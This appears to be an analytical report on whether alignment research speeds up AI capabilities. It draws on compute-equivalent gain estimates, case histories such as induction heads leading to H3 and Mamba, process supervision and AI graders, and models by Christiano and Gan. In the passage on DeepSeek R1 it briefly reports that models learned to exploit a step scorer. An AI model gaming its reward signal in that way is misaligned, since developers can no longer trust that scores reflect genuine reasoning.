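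Selection affected the results even more in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers report that these methods largely preserved general capability. However, they disqualified any method that significantly lowered scores for knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, so the remaining methods can't be used to estimate how often safety training reduces capability.

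The disqualification rule also allows moderate losses. A method failed only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's interval. On a 500-question test where the original model gets 60 percent right, each interval extends a little over four points either side, so a method could lose eight points and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may also harm abilities they did not test.

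The human researchers' methods in the same study are informative because nobody had tuned them to pass the tests. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the overall safety score and passed the capability check. At least in small models, then, it seems quite easy to design a safety method that doesn't improve safety or that reduces capabilities too much.

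None of these recent tests found a jump in usefulness like the one RLHF gave GPT-3. One reason may be that today's models already follow instructions well, so alignment training has less to add. Another is that the tests were mostly designed to detect losses in capability. They measured performance on exams and short instructions, so they might have missed a gain in what customers or agents could do with the model.

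### Compute-equivalent gain

A three-point gain on a science exam and a 73 percent preference rate are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement as a technique. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, then

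compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

A gain of 1 means the technique made no difference, and a gain below 1 is a safety tax. Researchers rarely have a larger model that matches the improved one exactly, so they may have to estimate C′ from a trend. Suppose 100 times more compute raises a test score by 20 points, and multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. A technique that raises the score by 5 points then has a gain of 100^(5/20) ≈ 3.2.

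Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results for techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Several came from alignment research, including the browsing model WebGPT, with a gain of about 13 on a question-answering test, and process supervision, with a gain of about 8 on a mathematics benchmark.

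InstructGPT's gain, measured as an equivalent increase in model size, depends almost entirely on the outcome tested. It was more than 3,900-fold for raters' preferences and more than 130-fold on one test of truthfulness and two of summarization, but there was no gain on many other language benchmarks. The 3,900 figure multiplies the gains from two steps. Supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase did. If developers would have used supervised fine-tuning anyway, only the second gain should be attributed to RLHF.

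Davidson and colleagues consider even the preference result too optimistic, because RLHF trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. More generally, the gain can be enormous when extra compute hardly helps. If 100 times more compute adds only 1 point to a score and a technique adds 3, the gain is 100³, or a million. Larger versions of GPT-3 were still not trained to follow instructions, so extra compute was a poor substitute for RLHF on this task. A gain of 3,900 in following instructions therefore does not mean that RLHF improved the model's other abilities as much as 3,900 times more compute would.

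Many of the estimates also rest on models that were not trained as efficiently as possible, and on benchmarks that a technique's inventors may have picked because they favor it. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but they call for controlled ones that use a single family of efficiently trained models and benchmarks chosen in advance. A similar experiment on an alignment technique would include a copy of the model trained with the next best method, and would test both usefulness and knowledge.

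### From compute to time

If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls at a steady rate, a compute-equivalent gain can be converted into time:

time gained in years = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth).

The earlier rule for a technique that multiplies capability also applies to efficiency. If efficiency improves 13-fold a year, a technique that doubles it equals ln(2)/ln(13) ≈ 0.27 years of efficiency progress, or about 3.2 months. The table compares this with the result for a slower, illustrative rate of 4-fold a year.

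| Compute-equivalent gain | Months gained at 13-fold a year | Months gained at 4-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 18.0 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 22.2 |
| 130 | 22.8 | 42.1 |
| 3,900 | 38.7 | 71.6 |

Applying the faster rate to InstructGPT gives estimates from zero to more than three years, depending on the benchmark. The upper figure is a rough estimate of how long developers might have waited for the same improvement in following instructions with only ordinary progress, if nobody had found another way to train for it. It is not a believable estimate of how far RLHF brought forward AI capabilities in general.

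The 13-fold rate comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill to estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. This is only a rough stand-in for the rate in the formula, because it measures the price of answering questions, not the compute needed for training. Better chips or lower profit margins can cut that price even if training becomes no more efficient.

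The price trend also measures how quickly a score becomes cheaper to reach after a model has first reached it. Progress at the frontier, where no model has yet reached the score, may be slower or faster. The price trend itself varies a lot between cases. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA-Diamond, which fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at a rate of 13-fold a year. At the faster pace, doubling efficiency would be worth less than two months of progress.

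For frontier models, a better rate would combine growth in training compute with growth in efficiency, since a developer without the technique could catch up through either. In an invented example, if compute grew 4-fold a year and better methods made each unit 3 times as productive over the same year, the combined rate would be 12-fold a year, and a doubling would equal about 3.3 months of growth. This is close to the result from Epoch AI's rate only because of the numbers chosen.

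A safety tax can be converted in the same way. Suppose ten times more compute would raise a model's average score by 10 points, and a safety technique lowers the score by 3. The gain is 10^(−3/10) ≈ 0.5, which at 13-fold growth a year is a delay of about 3.2 months. A company in a close race could therefore be reluctant to adopt the technique, even if the loss looks minor in a table of benchmark scores.

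### Rediscovery and the frontier

Even a perfect experiment would give the same result whether nobody else would have invented the technique for five years or another laboratory was about to publish it. Including the next best known method helps account for substitutes that already exist, but not for those that someone would have invented later. Estimating when those would have appeared requires historical evidence, such as cases of independent discovery.

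Results from small or old models also may not apply to the best current ones, because a technique's effect can grow or shrink with scale. Davidson and colleagues report that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more, but they found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with data from more recent models. Researchers could measure the trend by training models of several sizes with and without a technique, though extrapolating it to a frontier model would still involve some guesswork.

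Developers have tuned the rest of a modern training recipe to work with older techniques such as RLHF, so removing RLHF and changing nothing else would probably exaggerate its value. In a fair test, a team would have the time and computing power to build the best model it could without RLHF. This would be very expensive for a frontier model, and a company would have little commercial reason to do it.

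Testing a new alignment method on a partly trained frontier model is more practical, and Chen and colleagues have already done much of the work. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, the early version's alignment score reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Giving the early version long software and research tasks before and after this training would measure how the method affects capabilities in a model far stronger than those in most published tests.

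## Case histories of interpretability and scalable oversight

Interpretability research rarely produces a technique that researchers can test by adding it to one copy of a model and leaving it out of another. If it helps capabilities, it usually does so by giving someone an idea, so measuring its effect means tracing that idea from the original paper into later models. Scalable oversight has produced techniques that researchers can test, but companies often don't say which ones they use. Most of the evidence for both fields comes from a few case histories.

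### How to trace a case

A useful case history answers four questions.

1. **Did the later team say that it used the earlier work?** Two methods can look alike because both teams faced the same problem, so resemblance alone is weak evidence. It also matters whether the team borrowed a method, a finding or only a way of testing its own ideas.
2. **Did it need the idea?** The team may have had another route to the same design, or the borrowed part may have added little to the result.
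3. **Did the result reach leading models?** A design that wins on small models and then disappears has hardly changed when later capabilities arrive.
4. **Who else was close?** If another group had already published something similar, the borrowed idea may have saved only a few months.

People usually study a case because they already know of a link between the research and capabilities, which makes the average effect look too large. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 interpretability papers each bring capabilities forward by five days and the rest have no effect. The average is 0.1 days per paper, but a study of only those 20 would report five days, which is 50 times too high. The number of known cases can still be too low, because companies may keep some secret.

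Researchers could avoid this bias by picking alignment papers at random and tracing what each one led to, including the many that led to nothing. They could also trace every component of a strong open model back to its source. This second method would show how much of a successful recipe came from alignment research, but not how often alignment research contributes nothing.

### Induction heads

The best-documented interpretability case involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from those that seem relevant. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

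Two attention heads in different layers work together to repeat patterns from earlier in the text. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. When the current token is "cat", for example, the second, called the induction head, uses these records to find a token that followed an earlier "cat" and makes the model more likely to repeat it. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

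Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. Early in training, the gap jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), just as induction heads formed. In small models with only attention layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. The researchers did this work for safety reasons, hoping that understanding such mechanisms would help people anticipate dangerous abilities that appear suddenly.

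One of their experiments changed the architecture. A head finds relevant tokens by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier one, and the researchers mixed each key with the key before it:

new key = s × (this token's key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key),

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. Models with one layer, which normally cannot form induction heads, now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The researchers wanted to test their hypothesis, not build a better model, but developers have since made similar changes to improve performance.

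### H3 and Hyena

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the work grows with the square of the length. State space models need less because they keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) investigates why and introduces a new layer called H3.

Fu and colleagues used two small tests. In the induction head test, a special token appears twice, and the model must recall what followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and must answer "2" when it sees "a" again. They justified the tests by citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such abilities account for most in-context learning. The table gives accuracy on both tests and perplexity on web text, which measures prediction error (lower is better).

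| Model | Induction head test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not retain what came after a particular event or compare tokens at different places in the text. H3 added a short memory of the latest tokens, called a shift layer, and multiplied signals together to compare tokens. It closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and attention. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 as the first state space design to close most of the gap.

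The use of interpretability research is therefore well documented, but Fu and colleagues used it mainly to diagnose the problem. They credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, and took the multiplications from linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less compute. Another of their results casts doubt on how much the new layer mattered in practice. When they kept two ordinary attention layers, the H3 model reached a perplexity of 19.6 and the Gated State Spaces model reached 19.8. Both beat the pure transformer, and H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces was only 0.2 points, down from 3.0 without the attention layers.

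Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalized H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They describe their design tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. In Hazy Research's announcement, also titled *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), the team wrote that Hyena "would not have been possible without" several lines of earlier work, including research on how transformers work. The version on the Ermon Group blog cites Olsson and colleagues by name. In the same sentence, the team also thanks researchers who worked on long sequences and on convolutions, which combine nearby or distant inputs using learned weights. The acknowledgement is generous and doesn't show which contributions Hyena could have done without.

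Poli and colleagues reported that Hyena matched a transformer with 20 percent less training compute. That figure comes from models with 355 million parameters, for which Hyena took 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations to train and the transformer took 4.77 × 10¹⁹. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2, equal to just under a month of progress if efficiency improves 13-fold a year. In the comparison of smaller models, Hyena saved almost no compute. Using fewer operations also did not always make Hyena faster. The compute saving was for texts of about 2,000 tokens, but Hyena ran faster than a highly optimized version of attention only on texts longer than roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

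### What later models kept

H3 worried alignment researchers because it was an actual case of safety-motivated work, in this instance Anthropic's, helping a team design a model that might handle much longer texts. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that he knew of no idea borrowed from such work that had led to a lasting advance in leading models. He pointed to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that simple methods using more computing power usually beat designs that build in human ideas. But he added that, because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence and a single success could matter a great deal.

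Chan was right about the complete designs, at least for language. Together AI built StripedHyena, a language model with 7 billion parameters that combines parts of Hyena and transformers, but leading chatbots did not adopt the design. Hyena did better in biology, where Evo 2, a large DNA model released in 2025, uses a descendant of it. So whether a design "reached leading models" can depend on the field.

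Parts of H3 have lasted longer. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combined H3's design with a standard transformer component and made what the model remembers depend on the input. Its 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size. Gu and Dao motivated input-dependent memory with the induction head test and with selective copying, in which a model must remember some tokens and ignore others. Selective copying adapts an older test and exposes the same weakness, so they could probably have found the problem without the work on induction heads.

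Several recent open models mix layers like these with attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, which uses Mamba, and Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, which use related designs. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet layers. According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), these layers include a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) traces the short convolutions in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet back to H3. So an idea from H3 is now in widely used models, although none of them is an H3 model.

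Short convolutions are a small component that may matter a lot. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch to test "Canon layers", short convolutions that add to each token a weighted sum of itself and the three tokens before it. An 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers and a slightly different way of recording word order needed about 30 percent fewer training tokens to reach the same MMLU score. Ignoring the little compute the extra layers use, that is a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4, or about 1.7 months at the 13-fold annual rate. Allen-Zhu also found that a simple recurrent design with Canon layers matched the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet. Two very large open models, Inkling and Marin, have since added short convolutions.

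Research on induction heads does not deserve all the credit for this. In 2021, before Olsson and colleagues published, Google researchers used automated search to find Primer, a transformer design that applies short convolutions to queries, keys and values. Olsson and colleagues' mixed keys are in effect a convolution over two tokens, and Marin also applies its convolution to keys, but this similarity does not show that Marin's developers borrowed the idea.

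Primer is good evidence that the component would have appeared without interpretability research, but weaker evidence that it would have spread as quickly. The first study of Canon layers, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2025), says that Mamba and a related design inspired its convolutions, and that its authors learned of Primer only after releasing the paper. The idea spread through H3 even though Primer was available. If H3 brought the wider use of short convolutions forward by a year, the effect on capabilities would have been at most the 1.7 months, and only for developers who adopted them. Interpretability's share would be smaller, because H3 took its tests, but not the convolution, from that research.

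The episode also shows the limits of small tests. H3, Hyena and Mamba were all developed using tests of recall, but Allen-Zhu found that recurrent models that beat transformers on standard benchmarks were unreliable at retrieving a fact from only 500 tokens of context. This may be why developers still keep some attention layers.

### Other uses of interpretability

The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts collected more cases in reply to people who say that interpretability has not improved AI. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites four main ones:

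- In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for examining an image classifier's features to design a better one.
- Induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and a later design called BASED.
- Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to steps in a simpler explanation, improved ways of steering language models from inside.
- The discovery of "register tokens", spare positions in which an image model can store information, improved vision transformers.

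Potts adds that the field's study of attention has produced many improvements, and he counts informal analysis as interpretability. Under such a broad definition, interpretability almost certainly helps capabilities, since engineers usually study a model before improving it. But only the work on induction heads clearly began as alignment research. Zeiler and Fergus were trying to build better image classifiers. Potts also chose his examples to answer sceptics, so they cannot show how often interpretability research leads to an improvement.

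Potts offers a good reply to the bitter lesson. Researchers who studied how transformers record word order found simpler schemes that work on much longer texts, and scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. Short convolutions fit this argument too, since they are simple and still help large models.

Developers seem to use interpretability less often directly in training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways interpretability might help, such as skipping unnecessary computation, choosing training examples and designing components that are easier to understand. It cites H3 for the last, but describes most of the uses as possibilities. It also reports that developers generally train, evaluate and debug modern systems without relying on an understanding of how they work internally.

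Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) is an example of data selection. The researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to traits such as sycophancy, then flagged training examples likely to cause unwanted changes in behaviour by measuring how far each would push the model in those directions. They could also counteract the changes during training with little loss on MMLU. The method mainly reduced a safety tax and did not make the model more capable, but a developer could use directions linked to careless mathematics to filter data in the same way. The robotics team that Orgad and colleagues describe had already used a related approach to improve performance, dropping harmful demonstrations from its training data.

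### Process supervision and reasoning models

Scalable oversight more closely resembles the methods behind today's reasoning models, particularly in process supervision, which scores each step of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested this with about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. The researchers trained one model on these judgements and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of test problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the model trained on final answers. The paper suggested that process supervision might have a negative alignment tax, because the safer method also worked better.

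Some capabilities researchers clearly used the idea of scoring each step of a solution. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by a team that included researchers at DeepSeek, replaced the expensive human judgements with automatic ones. A model completed the solution several times from each step, and the step's score depended on how many attempts reached the right answer. DeepSeek adapted this method for its DeepSeekMath model in early 2024 and found that rewarding steps worked better than rewarding only the final answer.

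A year later, DeepSeek abandoned step scoring for its reasoning model R1. Its researchers found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and models learned to exploit the scorer. They decided that the benefits did not justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. An early version, R1-Zero, relied mainly on automatic answer-checking instead. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training, so step scoring was not necessary, at least for problems with checkable answers.

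OpenAI's o1 is harder to judge because the company has not published the details of the reward it used. Several people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, including Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, were among the main contributors to o1. The model probably benefited from what they had learned, but their involvement is not evidence that OpenAI rewarded o1 for individual steps.

Other groups were also close to process supervision. In June 2022, researchers at Peking University and Microsoft described a verifier that checked individual steps. That November, DeepMind found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers on school mathematics problems as rewarding each step, with less labelling. Scoring steps made more difference to whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound. R1 fits this pattern. The main advantage of process supervision may be sounder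 reasoning, which is what alignment researchers wanted, while a developer who only wants correct answers can often use something simpler.

### Critiques and AI graders

Developers can't grade an essay or a mathematical proof written in ordinary language just by checking its answer, so they need a grader. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on using AI as one. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained models to write critiques of summaries and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. On naturally occurring errors, trainers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time, and OpenAI said it had begun adding similar models to its RLHF process.

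The clearest link to a leading capabilities project is Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes, rewrites and judges its own answers. According to its report on V3, the open model that became the basis for R1, DeepSeek used this approach for questions without a clear answer, with V3's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek reported that this significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, but it did not show how well V3 would have done with human ratings or another AI grader.

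For other systems, the evidence of influence is mostly that their methods resemble alignment research. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) judged its own answers against written criteria during training. DeepSeekMath-V2, released that November, trained one model to find flaws in proofs and used a further check to catch flaws that the model had invented. The DeepSeek design closely resembles proposals for scalable oversight. However, asking a good language model to check text is a fairly obvious idea, and by early 2023 academic researchers were also publishing ways for models to criticize and improve their own answers. Alignment research may have brought AI graders forward by months, but others would very likely have tried them anyway.

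### Debate

Debate has the weakest link to leading models. When Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, they tested it on images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six pixels of each image identified 59.4 percent of the digits, but 88.9 percent when two AI debaters chose the pixels.

In 2023, researchers at MIT and Google had several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This improved results on arithmetic and factual questions. The researchers discussed the 2018 debate proposal as similar work, but credited Marvin Minsky's idea of a mind made up of many simple agents. Their method had no weaker judge, so it shares little with the 2018 proposal beyond the name and the use of several models. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024) found that such debates did not reliably beat simpler methods, like having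 a model answer several times and taking the most common answer. There is little public evidence that companies train their best models through debate.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Concern about H3 helped prompt Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, to discuss which interpretability results to publish. They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation. Otherwise, they thought existing work on particular networks had caused very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway. They were less confident about the future, because tools good enough to help alignment would probably help capabilities too. The small effect so far might only mean that interpretability was not yet very useful for anything.

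Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that researchers choose their audience according to the risk, publishing low-risk results widely but first showing a fundamental insight about neural networks to a few trusted people. Publication is hard to reverse, and they expected a few results to have most of the effect. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, was more worried. He thought that alignment required understanding models well enough to write one by hand, and that this knowledge would carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

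Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, agreed that the field had so far had little effect on either capabilities or alignment. But he put much more value on building a large, open academic field, and thought that secrecy would damage it. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard and thought that trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse researchers. He suggested they ask instead whether a result would directly help capabilities work without improving anyone's understanding of models. He also thought that drawing capabilities researchers into interpretability would be a gain. A critic answered that interpretability could also draw researchers towards capabilities, since transformer research had inspired Hyena.

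None of these people denied that interpretability can help capabilities, but they disagreed about how large the rare big effects would be, how soon other researchers would find the same things, and how much open publication helps alignment. If a typical result does nothing for capabilities and open publication doubles the number of people working on the problem, Nanda's policy is clearly better. If one result in a few hundred would make training ten times more efficient, holding back a few papers could be worth losing a lot of collaboration.

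The record so far cannot rule out rare large effects. Suppose one paper in 200 brings capabilities forward by 100 days and the others do nothing, for an average of half a day per paper. Someone who traced 50 randomly chosen papers would have a 78 percent chance (0.995⁵⁰) of finding no effect. Even with 200 papers, the chance would be 37 percent.

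## Expert estimates and simple models

Since case histories can't rule out rare large effects, people choosing alignment projects have mostly relied on judgement. A few have put numbers on their reasoning. The results make it easier to see which assumptions matter and which ones data could replace, but they aren't measurements.

### The three-factor estimate

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* in February 2023, partly in response to Paul Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF. In a comment on the post, someone who is apparently Christiano himself urged Conjecture to put numbers on its worry and offered a model with three factors:

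- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI catastrophes) as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano considers 1 or 10 percent a very conservative guess, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10 percent for researchers who ignore the problem when choosing projects.
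- C is the harm from bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. He guesses 10.

The harm from capabilities externalities, as a share of the value of safety work, is then

harm / value = A × B × C.

Suppose A and B are both 10 percent. Over a year, safety researchers bring capabilities forward by 0.1 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.12 months, or less than four days. If C is 10, the harm cancels 1.2 months of that year's safety progress, or 10 percent. If A is 1 percent instead, the harm cancels 1 percent of the year's safety progress.

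C is above 1 because faster capabilities take time away from everyone preparing for powerful AI, not only from safety researchers. If there are ten equally valuable kinds of preparation, losing a month means losing a month of each. Christiano thinks C used to be much lower than 10, because little useful preparation was happening, and will rise as the wider world responds to AI.

The result changes a great deal with B. The table keeps C at 10.

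| B | A = 1% | A = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100 percent, the harm cancels all the good that safety research does. Christiano calls B the most substantive disagreement because he has the impression that others in the safety community put it near 1, and often near 10 for "good alignment work". He accepts that a B of 1 would make externalities worth thinking about, and a B of 10 would make them a major consideration in choosing projects. But C is nearly as uncertain, since he mentions 2, 10 and 100 as possible numbers of other kinds of preparation, a fifty-fold range compared with a hundred-fold range for B.

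Christiano thinks most corrections would lower the estimate. The model treats capabilities research as the only thing bringing powerful AI closer, but better hardware, experience with products and a growing supply of trained staff also contribute. He gives capabilities research less than 30 percent of the credit, which would reduce the range to at most 0.3 to 3 percent, and his own estimate is about 1 percent. This fits another guess, apparently also his, that 10 percent more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because of crowding and the importance of computing power.

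Avoiding risky topics also harms safety research. Christiano guesses that ruling out 30 percent of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30 percent. The upper figure can't be right, since it would mean losing 120 percent of the field's output, but even the twofold figure makes avoidance hard to justify. At that figure, if externalities offset 10 percent of the value of safety work and all came from a few topics, avoiding those topics would be worthwhile only if they made up less than 5 percent of the work.

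The estimate would be much higher if adding people couldn't speed up alignment research. The alignment researcher Nate Soares gives a simplified example in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of those years, but the other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years from start to finish. Bringing capabilities forward by a month then removes a month that no amount of hiring can replace, so C could be far above 10. Christiano disagrees and says Soares presents no real evidence for this view.

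According to Christiano, critics more often think that supposed safety research doesn't make AI safer. If only a tenth of that research made AI safer, the ratio would be ten times higher. He replies that their main complaint should then be that the work is useless, which would be reason enough not to do it.

The harm also depends on whether progress slows later to compensate. Elsewhere in the same discussion, someone, apparently Christiano again, suggests that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because hardware, investment and staff training also take time. If time close to dangerous AI is worth twice as much as time now, the half-year gained later makes up for the year lost now. In 2023, Christiano still thought that faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

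A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group, urged caution about this argument because, in preliminary data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to affect the proportional rate of later progress. The evidence is weak because the dataset was small and the group did no rigorous statistics, but if the finding is right, there may be no later slowdown to offset the harm.

### Whether safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas

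Choosing a low B means assuming that safety researchers contribute little to capabilities unless they try to. In another forum exchange, a critic told someone, apparently Christiano, that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned about safety. The critic thought these people were unusually good at picturing very powerful AI and at looking for designs more interesting than "stack more layers". Examples included Christiano's early work on human feedback and the interpretability research behind H3.

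Christiano answered that capabilities researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that most clever ideas make no difference. He thinks the field has persistently overrated them compared with simply spending more money on larger models. He sees RLHF as a typical case of not being clever, because developers used a large model and trained it directly for what they wanted. If safety-minded people have sped up AI, he thinks they did so almost entirely by persuading the field to scale up sooner, especially through GPT-3. They did that deliberately, so it was not a side effect of safety research.

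The history of H3 only partly supports the critic, because its most lasting component, the short convolution, did not come from interpretability. RLHF is a better example for the critic. If one project in a hundred has a B of 50 and the rest have a B of 0.1, the average is about 0.6. A few cases like RLHF could therefore make Christiano's guess several times too low, even if it is right for nearly every project.

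Part of the disagreement is about whose work to count. Another commenter includes helping to create AI companies, and concludes that the safety community did a very significant fraction of the past decade's capabilities work. If alignment research is defined by its purpose, founding a company or training GPT-3 doesn't count. But alignment research may have helped bring together the people who did both, and an estimate of B based on published methods would leave this out.

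### Replacing the guesses with data

Researchers can already estimate A roughly. Silva and Oduro classified 6.4 percent of papers at major AI conferences in 2025 as safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites Anthropic's estimate, based on approximate labels, that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. Both figures fall within Christiano's range, but their similarity means little because one measures papers and the other measures computing power at a single company. A count of researchers at the leading companies would be closer to his definition.

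B compares what the same people contribute to capabilities under two choices of work. The citation study that comes closest to measuring this would follow researchers who have published both alignment and capabilities papers, much as Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did with inventors. If later capabilities papers used methods from 4 percent of these researchers' alignment papers and 20 percent of their capabilities papers, B would be about 0.2. Like any citation study, it would miss most of the effect of investment and of people changing employers.

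A study of funding changes could include those effects. Suppose 1 percent more alignment research raises capability by β percent, and 1 percent more capabilities research raises it by γ percent. Then

B = (β/γ) × (1 − A)/A.

If A is 10 percent, β is one-ninetieth of γ when B is 0.1 and one-ninth of γ when B is 1. To settle the disagreement, a study would have to distinguish between these two small effects, which would be very hard with only a handful of frontier companies.

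C is partly a judgement about what is valuable. Data on how many people work on security, regulation and model evaluation would give a starting point. If safety research accounted for a fifth of all preparation and every kind of work was equally useful per person, C would be 5. But nobody can observe whether the work is equally useful, and a month of preparation close to a dangerous threshold may be far more useful than a month years earlier.

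### A model with an assumed spillover

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan uses a number much like B. In Gan's model, an AI company normally devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator can require a larger share for safety and tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within limits on how much service customers may lose and how long capabilities may be delayed.

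Gan considers 13 versions of the model, which differ in how safety research works. In ten of them, it does nothing for capabilities. In the other three, each unit of computing power spent on safety advances capabilities as much as 0.2 units spent on capabilities research. If x is the share for capabilities research and s the share for safety, the speed of capabilities research relative to normal is

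speed = √[(x + 0.2s) / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05)].

The square root reflects diminishing returns to computing power. Suppose the regulator raises the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent and takes all of the increase from customers. Capabilities research then runs about 1.8 percent faster, since √(0.529/0.51) ≈ 1.018. A company that would have needed 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would get there about six days sooner.

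Gan assumed the value of 0.2 rather than estimating it from data. It is twice Christiano's guess for B and has no more evidence behind it. The model also uses the same spillover for every kind of safety research, although RLHF has probably helped capabilities much more than debate has.

The spillover does little direct harm. With the safety share at 14.5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 58.05 percent without a spillover and to 58.68 percent with one. The spillover therefore cancels 0.63 of the 16.95 percentage points of risk reduction from the extra safety research, or just under 4 percent. This is within Christiano's range of 1 to 10 percent, but it doesn't confirm his estimate, because Gan assumed the spillover and took the main risk figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

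The spillover matters more when the regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. The regulator must then choose shares that keep customers' losses within the limit even if there is no spillover. If there is one, the company finishes its capabilities research sooner, and customers get better models and more computing power earlier. They then lose less than the limit allows, so the regulator could have required more safety research.

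| Version of the model | Risk under the fixed shares | Risk if the regulator had known | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, no spillover | 58.05% | 58.05% | 0 points |
| Spillover added | 58.68% | 53.24% | 5.44 points |
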